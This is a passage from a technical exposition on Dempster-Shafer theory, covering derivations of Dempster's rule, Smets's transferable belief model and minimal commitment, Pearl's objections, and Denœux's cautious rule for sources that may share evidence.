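The most direct premise for deriving Dempster's rule is independence. In *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini proved a generalisation of the rule from explicit assumptions of probabilistic independence. Dempster also took his notion of independence from statistics, where it concerns events under a single probability distribution. Shafer defined belief functions without an underlying probability, and required instead that they rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Cattaneo objects that this makes independence even more problematic, and that we can justify the assumption only by analogy with situations where it proved sensible.

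In a 1986 paper on the uniqueness of Dempster's rule, Dubois and Prade proved that masses must be multiplied, from a premise that doesn't mention independence. They considered rules under which the joint mass of a pair is a function f of the two masses, m(B,C) = f(m₁(B), m₂(C)), and required the joint masses always to add up to one. That is, for every two finite lists of non-negative numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₖ that each add up to one, the sum of f(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all pairs must also be one. The only such function is the product, f(a,b) = ab.

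The original proof, which Kreinovich and Ferson, in *Why Product of Probabilities (Masses) for Independent Events?*, credit to Dubois, Prade and R. Giles, assumed that f is continuous. Kreinovich and Ferson showed that continuity is unnecessary, with a short argument:

1. Hold the second list fixed and let g(a) be the sum of f(a, bⱼ) over j. Then the values of g add up to one whenever their arguments do.
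2. For lists of two numbers, this means that g(1 − a) = 1 − g(a). For lists of three, it means that g(a) + g(a′) + g(1 − a − a′) = 1. Together, these give g(a + a′) = g(a) + g(a′).
3. A non-negative function with this property must be a constant times a. Since g(a) + g(1 − a) = 1, the constant is 1, so g(a) = a.
4. The sum of f(a, bⱼ) over j is therefore a. For a > 0, the function f(a,b)/a meets the same condition as g, now as a function of b, so it equals b. Hence f(a,b) = ab. For a = 0, the sum in step 3 is zero, so f(0,b) = 0.

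Step 3 shows that the marginals are correct even though the condition requires only the correct total. Most other functions do not give even that total. In the example, taking the smaller of the two masses for each pair gives 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.6 instead of 1.

The minimum rule of possibility theory doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that each joint mass depends only on the two masses being combined, but under the minimum rule it also depends on which focal sets those masses belong to. In the example, the pair ({u1,u2}, U) has masses 0.6 and 0.3, and the minimum rule gives it a joint mass of 0. If the first source instead puts 0.4 on {u1,u2} and 0.6 on U, the pair (U, U) has masses 0.6 and 0.3, and the minimum rule gives it a joint mass of 0.3.

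That prohibition introduces independence. If two sources repeat the same report, the joint mass should lie on the pairs of identical sets, but a function of only the numbers 0.6 and 0.6 can't take into account whether the sets are identical. The theorem also holds for ordinary probabilities, where the weakness is easier to see. If the chance of rain is 0.6 in one town and 0.7 in the next, the chance of rain in both could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The product is the only universal formula, but that doesn't make the weather in neighbouring towns independent. The theorem shows that a single formula that ignores everything except the two masses has to be the product, but not that we should want such a formula.

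Dubois and Prade themselves had doubts about having a single rule. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) quotes their remark that this is "not very fortunate in the scope of AI", a field that in their view tries to simulate the human mind. The theorem also supports only the conjunctive rule, because rescaling is a separate step. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson, 1993) later gave another derivation from two assumptions that it describes as fairly simple and apparently reasonable.

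### Maximum entropy and minimum information gain

A different premise keeps the spirit of minimum specificity but measures information in another way. Among the joint assignments with the right marginals, choose the one with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ m(B,C) log₂ m(B,C).

The entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its marginals, and reaches this limit only if the joint distribution is their product. Maximum entropy therefore gives the products of Dempster's rule. In the example we can also solve for x directly. The entropy is highest when

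(0.6 − x)(0.7 − x) = x(x − 0.3),

which simplifies to 0.42 − 1.3x = −0.3x, so x = 0.42.

In *Combination of Evidence Using the Principle of Minimum Information Gain*, Wong and Lingras define the information gained by combining m₁ and m₂ as H(m₁) + H(m₂) − H, where H is the joint entropy, and choose the joint assignment with the smallest gain. The marginals determine the first two terms, so minimising the gain is the same as maximising the joint entropy.

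| x | Joint entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.571 | 0.281 |
| 0.42 | 1.852 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.295 | 0.557 |

These scores can select a value in the middle of the range because entropy, unlike the three indices, is not a weighted sum of the masses.

The gain is what information theorists call mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one message from the other. It is zero exactly when the messages are independent. The method therefore derives independence instead of assuming it, but only by treating a lack of information about dependence as a reason to adopt the joint distribution without any. This is the same step as assigning equal chances to answers we know nothing about, and the first argument for belief functions was that we shouldn't do that.

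The result also depends on which entropy we maximise. The joint entropy measures our uncertainty about which pair of messages the senders sent, although the question concerns the answer in U. These two uncertainties can differ when different pairs have the same intersection. In the case where both sources support {u1,u2}, maximising the joint entropy gives Dempster's belief of 0.88. If we maximise the entropy of the combined masses instead, the mass on U should be as close to one half as possible. It can be at most 0.3, so the belief in {u1,u2} is 0.7, as under the minimum rule.

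One advantage of Wong and Lingras's approach is that it can use partial knowledge of the dependence. Suppose we know that the second source is informative in 90% of the cases in which the first one is. Then x = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which determines all the joint masses in this small example. With more focal sets, such knowledge would determine some of the joint masses and the method would choose the rest.

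The method agrees with Dempster's rule only if no two focal sets are disjoint, because Wong and Lingras require disjoint pairs to have a joint mass of zero. In their example on T = {t1, t2, t3}, one source puts 0.8 on {t1,t2} and 0.2 on T. The other puts 0.7 on {t2,t3}, 0.2 on {t3} and 0.1 on T. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of the disjoint sets {t1,t2} and {t3}, removes the resulting 0.16 and rescales.

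| Set | Dempster's rule | Minimum information gain |
|---|---|---|
| {t2} | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| {t3} | 0.048 | 0.2 |
| {t1,t2} | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| {t2,t3} | 0.167 | 0 |
| T | 0.024 | 0 |

Under Dempster's rule, the belief in {t1,t2} falls from 0.8 to 0.762, although the second source gives that set a plausibility of 0.8. Wong and Lingras consider this unreasonable, and under their method no belief falls below its value in either source.

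Their example doesn't test the entropy criterion, however, because only one joint assignment meets the constraints, not many as they say. The 0.2 on {t3} can pair only with T in the first source. That uses up all of T's mass of 0.2, so {t1,t2} must pair with the remaining 0.7 and 0.1. The improvement comes entirely from excluding disjoint pairs. The entropy criterion would matter if the first source put 0.7 on {t1,t2} and 0.3 on T. The set {t3} would still take 0.2 of T's mass, leaving 0.1 free. Minimum information gain would split that 0.1 between {t2,t3} and T in the second source in the ratio of their masses, 7 to 1, so it assumes independence wherever the constraints allow.

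### Conjunction and entailment

Yager described Dempster's rule as a conjunction followed by an entailment. The conjunction multiplies the masses and places the products on intersections. Entailment weakens a statement under Zadeh's principle, which for a mass assignment allows mass to move from a focal set to sets that contain it.

If no two focal sets are disjoint, the conjunction alone gives Dempster's result. If some are, part of the mass lands on the empty set. Every set contains the empty set, so entailment allows this mass to move to any set. In the first section's example of conflict, the conjunction left 0.25 on the empty set, 0.4 on {a}, 0.25 on {b,c} and 0.1 on Ω. Dividing the 0.25 among the other three sets in proportion to their masses gives 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, the same masses as rescaling.

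Entailment permits this rescaling but doesn't require it. Moving all of the 0.25 to Ω is equally legitimate, and gives 0.4 on {a}, 0.25 on {b,c} and 0.35 on Ω. This scores 0.64 on Yager's index, compared with 0.74 after rescaling, so someone who applied minimum specificity to the entailment step would not rescale. The entailment reading also doesn't explain the products, which come from the conjunction, where independence is assumed.

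### Least commitment with added conditions

Pichon and Denœux come closest to deriving the conjunctive rule from least commitment. In their proof, a source that puts mass 1 − w on a set A and w on the frame has weight w on A, so a low weight means strong support. If two such sources support the same set, the conjunctive rule multiplies their weights. In the case above, the weights 0.4 and 0.3 multiply to 0.12, which leaves a belief of 0.88 in {u1,u2}.

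Smets showed that any assignment with some mass on the frame has a unique set of weights, one for each subset other than the frame, although some weights may exceed 1. For example, masses of 0.4 on {a,b}, 0.4 on {a,c} and 0.2 on {a,b,c} correspond to a weight of 1/3 on each pair and 1.8 on {a}. Combining two independent sources, one with a weight of 1/3 on {a,b} and the other with a weight of 1/3 on {a,c}, would put a mass of 4/9 on {a}, and the weight of 1.8 cancels it.

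Pichon and Denœux impose two conditions on a rule of combination:

- The combined weight of each set depends only on the two sources' weights for that set.
- A vacuous source, which has a weight of 1 on every set, changes nothing.

Under these conditions, the combined weight provably never exceeds the product of the two weights. A rule that allowed a higher weight would produce negative masses for some pairs of sources. Since lower weights mean more commitment, the conjunctive rule, which gives exactly this product, is the least committed rule that meets the conditions.

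The proof needs sources with weights above 1. If no weight exceeds 1, which Shafer called the separable case, a rule that takes the smaller weight for each set also meets both conditions and is less committed than the product. Kennes (2013) had already studied a most cautious conjunction for separable belief functions in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective*, a paper dating from 1991. Kennes used category theory, with belief states as the objects and updates on distinct evidence by Dempster's rule as the transitions between them. The conjunction of two belief states is the least updated state that such transitions can reach from both.

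For each set, this conjunction takes the smaller of the two sources' weights. When both sources support {u1,u2}, it keeps the weight of 0.3 and gives a belief of 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.88. When one source supports {u1,u2} and the other {u2,u3}, the smaller weights are 0.4 on {u1,u2} and 0.3 on {u2,u3}, because each source has a weight of 1 on the set that the other supports. Combining these by the conjunctive rule gives x = 0.42, the same value as Dempster's rule.

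So one form of caution selects 0.42 in the original example, and Kennes stresses that it requires no assumption that the sources are distinct. But the product is already built into its ordering, which counts one belief state as more committed than another only if independent evidence could lead from the second to the first. The result of the minimum rule, x = 0.6, fails this test. To reach it from the first source, the added evidence would need a commonality of 0.3/1 = 0.3 for {u1,u2} and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for U, which is impossible because no set can have a lower commonality than a set that contains it.

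## How does the transferable belief model use the same idea?

Smets calls the idea the principle of minimal commitment, which means that a proposition should never get more support than the evidence justifies. Kennes lists minimum specificity, minimum commitment and maximum plausibility as names for a single principle. The transferable belief model uses the principle to complete a partly stated belief. In 1992, Klawonn and Smets also used it to choose how a belief should change when new evidence arrives.

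### Support without probabilities

In this model, a degree of belief is the amount of support that the evidence justifies, so caution follows from the definition. In the murder case from the first section, the witness's testimony gave a belief of 0.7 that the killer is male. Smets then supposes that the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, so the 0.7 goes to the set {Phil, Tom} and none of it to either man individually. If we learn that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom. This transfer gives the model its name, and it doesn't require a probability that Phil did it.

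The transferable belief model uses probabilities only when someone has to make a decision. Smets imagines a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. If the guard had to bet, equal sharing would give C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3. The guard then reads that C1 and D1 always occur together. If those probabilities were the guard's beliefs, at least one would have to change, and the guard would have no reason to choose one over the other. In Smets's model, the guard's belief in C1 and in D1 is 0 both before and after reading this, so neither has to change.

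Because the two betting rates still differ, someone could buy a bet on D1 from the guard at 1/3, sell the guard a bet on C1 at 1/2, and gain 1/6 whatever happened. The guard therefore has to settle on one list of options before placing any bets.

Because the model allows mass on the empty set, Smets compares commitment by plausibility, with higher plausibilities meaning less commitment. Total contradiction puts all the mass on the empty set, so every belief and every plausibility is 0. Comparing beliefs would therefore rank it as less committed than total ignorance, while comparing plausibilities correctly ranks it as the most committed state.

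### Conditioning as the least committed change

Klawonn and Smets represent learning by a specialisation matrix. The row for each set of answers lists the fraction of that set's mass that moves to each of its subsets. New information can therefore move mass from {b,c} only to subsets of {b,c}.

Suppose we learn that the answer lies in a set C. Every answer outside C must then have a plausibility of 0. Many matrices achieve this for every starting belief. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the matrix that always gives the least committed result moves the mass of each set A to A ∩ C, which is Dempster's conditioning without rescaling.

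For the masses from the first section and C = {a,c}, the theorem compares updates such as these:

| Starting mass | Dempster's conditioning | A more committed update |
|---|---|---|
| {a}: 0.3 | moves to {a} | moves to {a} |
| {b,c}: 0.5 | moves to {c} | moves to {c} |
| Ω: 0.2 | moves to {a,c} | moves to {a} |
| Result | {a} 0.3, {c} 0.5, {a,c} 0.2 | {a} 0.5, {c} 0.5 |

Both updates rule out b. The update on the right also lowers the plausibility of c from 0.7 to 0.5, although the evidence against b doesn't count against c.

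The theorem holds because a permitted matrix can move mass from A only to subsets of A ∩ C. Conditioning first and then narrowing further therefore gives the same result as applying the matrix. Klawonn and Smets state the theorem for the plausibility ordering, but this argument shows that every alternative is a specialisation of Dempster's result. All five orderings therefore agree, which rarely happens outside nested evidence.

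Dempster's result is the least committed only among specialisations. Moving the 0.5 from {b,c} to {a,c} would also rule out b, and would leave 0.3 on {a} and 0.7 on {a,c}, which is less committed. The theorem excludes this move because {a,c} is not a subset of {b,c}. The case for Dempster's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that learning must be a specialisation, which some of the model's probabilistic critics reject.

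### From conditioning to the conjunctive rule

Most evidence doesn't rule answers out with certainty, so we need matrices other than those for conditioning to represent it. Klawonn and Smets require that the order in which we learn things not matter. Their Theorem 2 shows that the only matrices that commute with every conditioning are those that carry out the conjunctive rule.

Applying a matrix to complete ignorance, where all the mass is on Ω, gives the matrix's row for Ω, which we can call m₂. If we then learn that the answer is in C, we get m₂ conditioned on C. If we learn this first, all the mass is on C when the other evidence arrives, so we get the matrix's row for C. For the two results to be equal, the row for C must be m₂ conditioned on C, so the row for Ω determines all the others.

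The first section had a source with 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on Ω. The rows of its matrix that we need are:

| Mass on | Moves to |
|---|---|
| {a} | {a}: 1 |
| {b,c} | {b}: 0.5, {b,c}: 0.5 |
| Ω | {a,b}: 0.5, Ω: 0.5 |

Applying these rows to the masses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gives the same result as the conjunctive rule in the first section. If the row for {b,c} instead moved everything to {b}, the result would depend on the order of the evidence. Someone who started from ignorance would have 0.5 on {b} after learning "b or c" last, but 1 after learning it first.

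We can also use the matrices to see why commonalities multiply. The fraction of mass that stays on a set is that set's commonality under the new evidence, which is 1 for {a} and 0.5 for {b,c} and Ω. When we apply two matrices in turn, we multiply the fractions that stay. We can also retract evidence by dividing by its commonalities. Here {b,c} has a combined commonality of 0.35, and dividing by 0.5 restores the original 0.7.

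### Minimal commitment for a whole rule

Theorem 4 derives the conjunctive rule without requiring commutativity. Given evidence m₀, some matrices produce a result at least as committed as m₀, whatever belief we apply them to. Among all such matrices, the conjunctive rule's matrix for m₀ always gives the least committed result.

The proof treats each row separately. The row for A is the result for someone who started out certain of A, so it must be at least as committed as m₀. All its mass is already on subsets of A, so conditioning it on A changes nothing. Conditioning both sides of a plausibility comparison preserves the comparison, so the row is at least as committed as m₀ conditioned on A, which is the conjunctive rule's row for A. Averaging the rows, weighted by any starting masses, extends this comparison to every starting belief.

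In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of his work, Smets (2005) summarised the paper as justifying Dempster's rule as "the least committed commutative specialization". That description merges two separate arguments. Theorem 2 uses commutativity and Theorem 4 compares degrees of commitment, but neither does both.

Theorem 4 gives a different result from the previous section because it applies minimal commitment to the choice of one matrix for all beliefs, rather than to the choice of a result for two particular beliefs. When one source puts 0.6 on {u1,u2} and the other puts 0.7 on it, the least committed combination gives {u1,u2} a belief of 0.7, but the conjunctive rule gives 0.88. To get 0.7, a matrix would have to move a quarter of the first source's 0.4 on U to {u1,u2}, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Applied to complete ignorance, that matrix would give {u1,u2}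 a belief of only 0.25, which is less committed than m₀, so the theorem excludes it.

### Where independence enters

Both theorems assume independence by representing new evidence as a matrix that we fix before we know which belief it will act on. The row for {u1,u2} describes what the new evidence does for someone who is certain of {u1,u2}. The matrix applies that same row to the mass of 0.6 that a report has placed on {u1,u2}, and the row for U to the other 0.4. In Shafer's comparison with coded messages, this corresponds to the two senders picking their codes independently.

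This is a strong assumption, because no single matrix can handle both new and repeated evidence. Suppose a report puts 0.6 on {u1,u2}. It should move 0.6 of the mass from U to {u1,u2} for someone with no other evidence, but nothing for someone who has already heard the same report.

Klawonn and Smets restrict their rule to distinct evidence. New evidence E is distinct from what we already have if no informative evidence F follows from both. Taken literally, this condition is too strict. The statement "either E or the earlier evidence holds" always follows from both, and Klawonn and Smets accept such statements as evidence in the same paper. If both sources support {u1,u2}, that statement also supports {u1,u2} to some extent, so two sources that agree could never be distinct.

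Smets later called distinctness "an ill-defined concept" and suggested the word "non-interactive" instead. By this he meant only that the combined belief is a function of the two separate beliefs. That condition is too weak to justify multiplication, because the minimum rule for possibility distributions also meets it. Still, the theorems imply that anyone who accepts that one matrix can represent a piece of evidence, and that learning should commute with conditioning, has to multiply.

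### Evidence joined by "or"

Sometimes we know only that at least one of two pieces of evidence holds. One of two witnesses may be reliable, for example, though we can't tell which. The disjunctive rule, which Dubois and Prade proposed in 1986, multiplies the masses as before but places each product on the union of the two sets instead of the intersection:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over the pairs with B ∪ C = A.

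The first source has masses of 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω, and the second has 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on Ω. Only the pair {a} and {a,b} has a union smaller than Ω, so the disjunctive rule puts 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on {a,b} and the remaining 0.85 on Ω. When neither source has mass on the empty set, this rule multiplies beliefs, just as the conjunctive rule multiplies commonalities. Here Bel({a,b}) is 0.3 under the first source and 0.5 under the second, so the combined belief is 0.15.

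Smets (1993) used the same rule for conditional beliefs. Suppose a symptom x has a chance of 0.8 under disease θ1 and 0.3 under disease θ2, and we know only that the patient has one of the two. The rule treats the chances under the two diseases as independent. The symptom is certain to occur only if both diseases would produce it, so our belief that it will occur is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. We can rule it out only if neither disease would produce it, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

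This interval, from 0.24 to 0.86, is wider than probability theory allows, because the chance of the symptom must lie between 0.3 and 0.8 however likely θ1 and θ2 are. The rule would give exactly 0.3 and 0.8 if the draws for the two diseases agreed as often as possible. Independence can therefore make the disjunctive result less committed, whereas it made the conjunctive result more committed when both sources supported the same set.

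### From observations to causes

Doctors usually need the reverse inference, from symptom to disease. Smets first solved this problem in his 1978 thesis on medical diagnosis and called his solution the generalized Bayesian theorem. Unlike Bayes' theorem, it needs no prior probabilities for the diseases. Denœux (2021) derives it in three steps in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*. We can follow them with the plausibilities pl(x|θ1) = 0.8 and pl(x|θ2) = 0.3.

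1. Turn each conditional belief into a joint belief about disease and symptom. If a mass supports "the symptom is in C" given θ1, it moves to the set "either the disease isn't θ1, or the symptom is in C". This is the largest set that leaves C when we condition on θ1. Any other joint belief with the same conditional belief is a specialisation of this one, so it is the least committed.
2. Condition on the observation x. Under θ1, the masses on sets that exclude x add up to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and they now imply that the disease isn't θ1. The other 0.8 implies nothing about the disease. In the same way, θ2 has 0.7 against it.
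3. Combine the two results by the conjunctive rule. With Θ = {θ1, θ2}, evidence against θ2 is mass on {θ1}, and evidence against θ1 is mass on {θ2}:

| | {θ1}: 0.7 | Θ: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| {θ2}: 0.2 | ∅: 0.14 | {θ2}: 0.06 |
| Θ: 0.8 | {θ1}: 0.56 | Θ: 0.24 |

The masses are 0.56 on {θ1}, 0.06 on {θ2}, 0.24 on {θ1, θ2} and 0.14 on the empty set, which reflects the possibility that neither disease explains the symptom. All the support for θ1 comes from the evidence against θ2, because a high plausibility of x under θ1 doesn't count in favour of θ1. Denœux compares this with a significance test, in which a low p-value counts against a hypothesis but a high one doesn't support it.

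The plausibility of the pair given x is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, the same as the plausibility of x given the pair under the disjunctive rule. The equality pl(θ|x) = pl(x|θ) holds for every set of diseases θ.

If we have a prior probability of 0.5 for each disease, combining it with these masses and rescaling gives θ1 a probability of 0.4/0.55 ≈ 0.727, the same value as Bayes' theorem. Without a prior, the betting probability of θ1 is (0.56 + 0.12)/0.86 ≈ 0.791, so ignorance about the diseases leads to different bets than equal prior probabilities do.

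The theorem also gives consistent results for repeated observations if the plausibilities of the symptoms multiply under each disease. If a second symptom has plausibilities of 0.5 and 0.9, applying the theorem once to the pair of symptoms, whose joint plausibilities are 0.4 and 0.27, gives the same masses as applying it to each symptom and combining the results.

### How far minimal commitment determines the theorem

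Minimal commitment justifies step 1 for each disease separately, but the products in step 3 need another assumption. Denœux requires the conditional beliefs to come from independent sources, for example data on two non-overlapping groups of patients. Without this assumption, the mass on both diseases could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and the mass on the empty set anything from 0 to 0.2. The plausibility ordering would select 0.1 for both diseases and 0 for the empty set, and the commonality ordering 0.3 and 0.2. As with the conjunctive rule, neither ordering selects the product.

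Xu and Smets (2013), in their 1994 paper *Evidential Reasoning with Conditional Belief Functions*, show that conditional beliefs don't determine a joint belief. Suppose the belief about b is the same whether a or not-a holds: 0.2 on b, 0.2 on not-b and 0.6 uncommitted between them. Xu and Smets find two different joint beliefs with these conditionals, both of which put 0.4 on the set of all four combinations. Multiplying the conditional masses, which Smets calls the ballooning extension, puts 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on that set. The least committed joint belief by plausibility puts 0.2 there and 0.2 on each set of three combinations. So the joint belief behind the theorem combines the least committed belief for each condition and treats these beliefs as independent, but it is not the least committed joint belief overall.

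Xu and Smets worked with conditional beliefs for practical reasons. If two variables have four possible values each, a joint belief may need 2¹⁶ = 65,536 numbers, while the conditional form needs at most 2⁸ = 256. People also find it easier to state what they would expect given each cause than to state a joint belief.

### Objections from probability

Several critics, including Levi, the philosopher Henry Kyburg and the logician Frans Voorbraak, argue that Dempster's rules give wrong answers when we interpret belief as a bound on a probability. Kyburg and Voorbraak pointed out that Dempster's conditioning can give a different result from conditioning every compatible probability distribution, as in the first section's example where we learn that c is false.

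The table repeats the comparison for the news that b is false and adds geometric conditioning, which keeps only the focal sets that already lie inside {a,c} and rescales their masses.

| Method | {a} | {c} | {a,c} | Range for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's conditioning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Conditioning every distribution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Geometric conditioning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

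Conditioning every distribution gives the less committed result that Theorem 1 excluded, so for these critics minimal commitment counts against Dempster's conditioning. The 0.5 on {b,c} might belong entirely to b, in which case it has no bearing on c once we learn that b is false.

Smets defends the transfer to c with an example about faulty equipment. One circuit has failed, and it came from factory A or factory B. Suppose our belief is 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. We then learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink, and a sensor shows that the broken circuit isn't pink. In Smets's view, this gives us no reason to change the 0.4. If we had learned instead that factory B never used pink, everyone would agree that the 0.4 should stay, and both facts leave the same possibilities for the broken circuit, green from A or white from B.

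A probabilistic critic will reply that the facts differ. If some of B's circuits are pink, the sensor has ruled out some of the ways in which B could be responsible but none of the ways in which A could, so the probability of A rises above 0.4 and could be as high as 1. Smets answers that this argument treats the broken circuit as a random draw from a population with known or unknown proportions, an assumption the story does not include. He accepts the Bayesian answer when there is a random draw.

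*A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) notes that Smets also distinguished revision, which leads to Dempster's unnormalised conditioning, from focusing, which leads to geometric conditioning. Revision changes our beliefs in response to a new fact, while focusing applies existing beliefs to a narrower class of cases.

### Pearl's objections to if-then rules

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl objected to how belief functions handle incomplete knowledge, especially if-then rules. He argued that the usual encoding leads to counterintuitive conclusions when we chain rules, reason by cases or reverse a rule (contraposition). That encoding is the least committed joint belief from step 1 above, so his criticism applies directly to Smets's use of the principle.

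For example, suppose one rule supports c to degree 0.9 if a is true, and another supports c to degree 0.9 if a is false. Since a must be true or false, we would expect a belief of 0.9 in c, which is what probability theory gives. The disjunctive rule gives only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ten such cases instead of two, the belief falls to about 0.35.

Reversing a rule causes a different problem. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease, and we know nothing about healthy people's results. The encoding puts a mass of 0.9 on "no disease, or a positive test", so a negative test gives a belief of 0.9 that the person is healthy. But given only this rule, the probability that the person is healthy could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, if every healthy person also tested positive, a negative test would prove that the person had the disease. If we add that fact to the model, the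 belief that the person is healthy falls to 0, but 0.9 of the mass goes to the empty set and only 0.1 to the disease.

Such numbers make sense under Pearl's reading of Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence proves A, not the probability that A is true. The two rules together prove c only if both are in force, which has a probability of 0.81. On this reading, the usual mistake is to treat 0.81 as an estimate of how likely c is. In a mailing list post, Pearl (1999) said this interpretation had settled all his earlier difficulties with the theory.

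### Smets's reply and its costs

Smets replied to Pearl in a 1992 paper, *Resolving misunderstandings about belief functions*. Klawonn and Smets give the reply in general form. They argue that the objections don't apply to the transferable belief model because they depend on interpreting belief functions as a kind of upper and lower probability, and the model uses no concept of probability.

The reply works well against Levi, Kyburg and Voorbraak, whose objections depend on a probability distribution that the evidence only partly reveals. It works less well against reasoning by cases, because the expectation that c should have a belief of 0.9 if it has 0.9 in every case doesn't depend on a probability for a. Smets can still say that support from two separate rules requires both to be in force, but that explanation is Pearl's, and it interprets beliefs as probabilities of proof.

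Smets rejects that interpretation as a basis for the model. If Bel(A) is the probability that we can prove A, then using ordinary probability theory to condition on the fact that we can prove "a or c" gives geometric conditioning. To get Dempster's conditioning, we would have to assume that learning the fact changes what can be proved. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* recommends probability of provability as the standard model for understanding belief functions, and criticises Smets for denying all links to probability. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts Pearl's argument under his assumptions, but questions whether the meaning of a belief always has to be independent of the process that produced the evidence.

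Independence is also harder to define without probabilities, as Cattaneo objected. This matters most for the conjunctive rule, because its products are justified only by independence. Someone who takes the codes literally can check against data whether two senders choose their codes independently, but someone who rejects the codes has only the notion of distinct evidence, which Smets himself found ill-defined.

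Another drawback is that users of the model must judge when a probability exists. People often know something about the proportions without knowing that the case at hand is a random draw, and the Bayesian answer can then differ greatly from Dempster's.

Smets argues, as a partial answer to critics, that beliefs without probabilities can show up in people's bets because the converted betting rates depend on how the options are listed. In the first section, merging b and c raised the betting rate for a from 0.367 to 0.4. If we split b and c into ten options each, the rate falls to about 0.31, and if we split a into ten and merge b and c, it rises to about 0.48. Smets credits Wilson with showing that the rates from all possible lists make up exactly the family of distributions between Bel and Pl. The betting rate for a ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, so someone's bets under enough different lists would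 reveal the belief and plausibility of a. This only works if the person shares masses equally when betting, which a critic of the model would question.

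## What should be done when two sources may share evidence?

Suppose two newspapers carry the same witness's report, which puts mass 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on the frame. If we treat the newspapers as independent, Dempster's rule raises the belief in {a} to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A third newspaper raises it to 0.936, although the witness has added nothing. An idempotent rule keeps the belief at 0.6.

If we don't know how the two reports are related, any joint mass assignment whose marginals match the two reports is possible. The joint mass x on the pair ({a},{a}) can then be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The combined belief in a is 1.2 − x, so it ranges from 0.6, if the reports are copies, to 1, if one of them is always informative when the other is not.

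Dempster's rule requires that we count no elementary item of evidence twice, as Denœux (2007) explains in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*. Random samples that don't overlap clearly meet this requirement. Experts who share some of their experience do not, and often nobody can describe how much they share. Averaging the two mass assignments would leave a repeated report unchanged, but if we average three sources one at a time, the result depends on the order. If we average the first two and then average the result with the third, the third gets half the weight.

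### Removing what the sources share

The problem is easy if we know the shared evidence. As before, a source that puts mass w on the frame and the rest on a set has weight w on that set, and the conjunctive rule multiplies weights. Suppose both newspapers rely on the witness, who has weight 0.4 on {a}. The first newspaper also has a private source with weight 0.5 on {a}, and the second has one with weight 0.8. Their stories then have weights of 0.2 and 0.32 on {a}, which give beliefs of 0.8 and 0.68 in a.

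Dempster's rule multiplies these weights to get 0.064, a belief of 0.936, and so counts the witness twice. Dividing by 0.4 removes the second count and gives a weight of 0.16 and a belief of 0.84. Smets's general formula does the same with commonalities:

q₁₂(A) = q₁(A) · q₂(A) / q₀(A),

where q₀ describes the shared evidence. Smets acknowledged that finding q₀ takes a close comparison of where the two bodies of evidence came from. Kallel and Le Hégarat-Mascle proposed in 2009 to estimate q₀ from the two beliefs alone, by first combining them with a cautious rule and then solving the formula for q₀. Destercke and Dubois object that this treats a cautious assumption about the dependence as if it were knowledge of it.

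### A weight for every set

Denœux's cautious rule is for cases where the shared evidence is unknown. It uses the weights that Smets defined for any mass assignment with some mass on the frame:

w(A) = Π q(B)^s, over the sets B that contain A, where s = (−1)^(|B| − |A| + 1).

In words, we divide by the commonality of A, multiply by those of the sets with one more member, divide by those with two more, and so on. For the first section's example, with 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω, this gives:

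- w({a}) = (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4
- w({b,c}) = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286
- w(∅) = (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2)/(1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 1.75

All other weights are 1. Two independent sources with weights of 0.4 on {a} and 0.286 on {b,c} would put 0.6 × 0.714 ≈ 0.43 on the empty set. The weight of 1.75 cancels this mass, so the example has none there. Smets interpreted a weight above 1 as a "debt of belief", meaning that we have reasons not to believe the set and need some evidence for it before we start to believe it.

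The weights also define an ordering, in which one assignment is at least as committed as another if none of its weights is higher than the other's weight on the same set. This holds exactly when we can get the first assignment by combining the second with independent evidence whose weights never exceed 1. The first is therefore a specialisation of the second.

However, unlike the other orderings, the weight ordering does not rank complete ignorance as the least committed state. The vacuous assignment has weight 1 on every set. The example above is more committed than the vacuous assignment on {a} and {b,c} but less committed on the empty set, so the two are not comparable.

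### Taking the smaller weight

Denœux starts with sets. If one reliable source places the answer in A and another places it in B, we should adopt the largest set contained in both, A ∩ B. For mass assignments, the corresponding choice is the least committed assignment that is at least as committed as each source's assignment.

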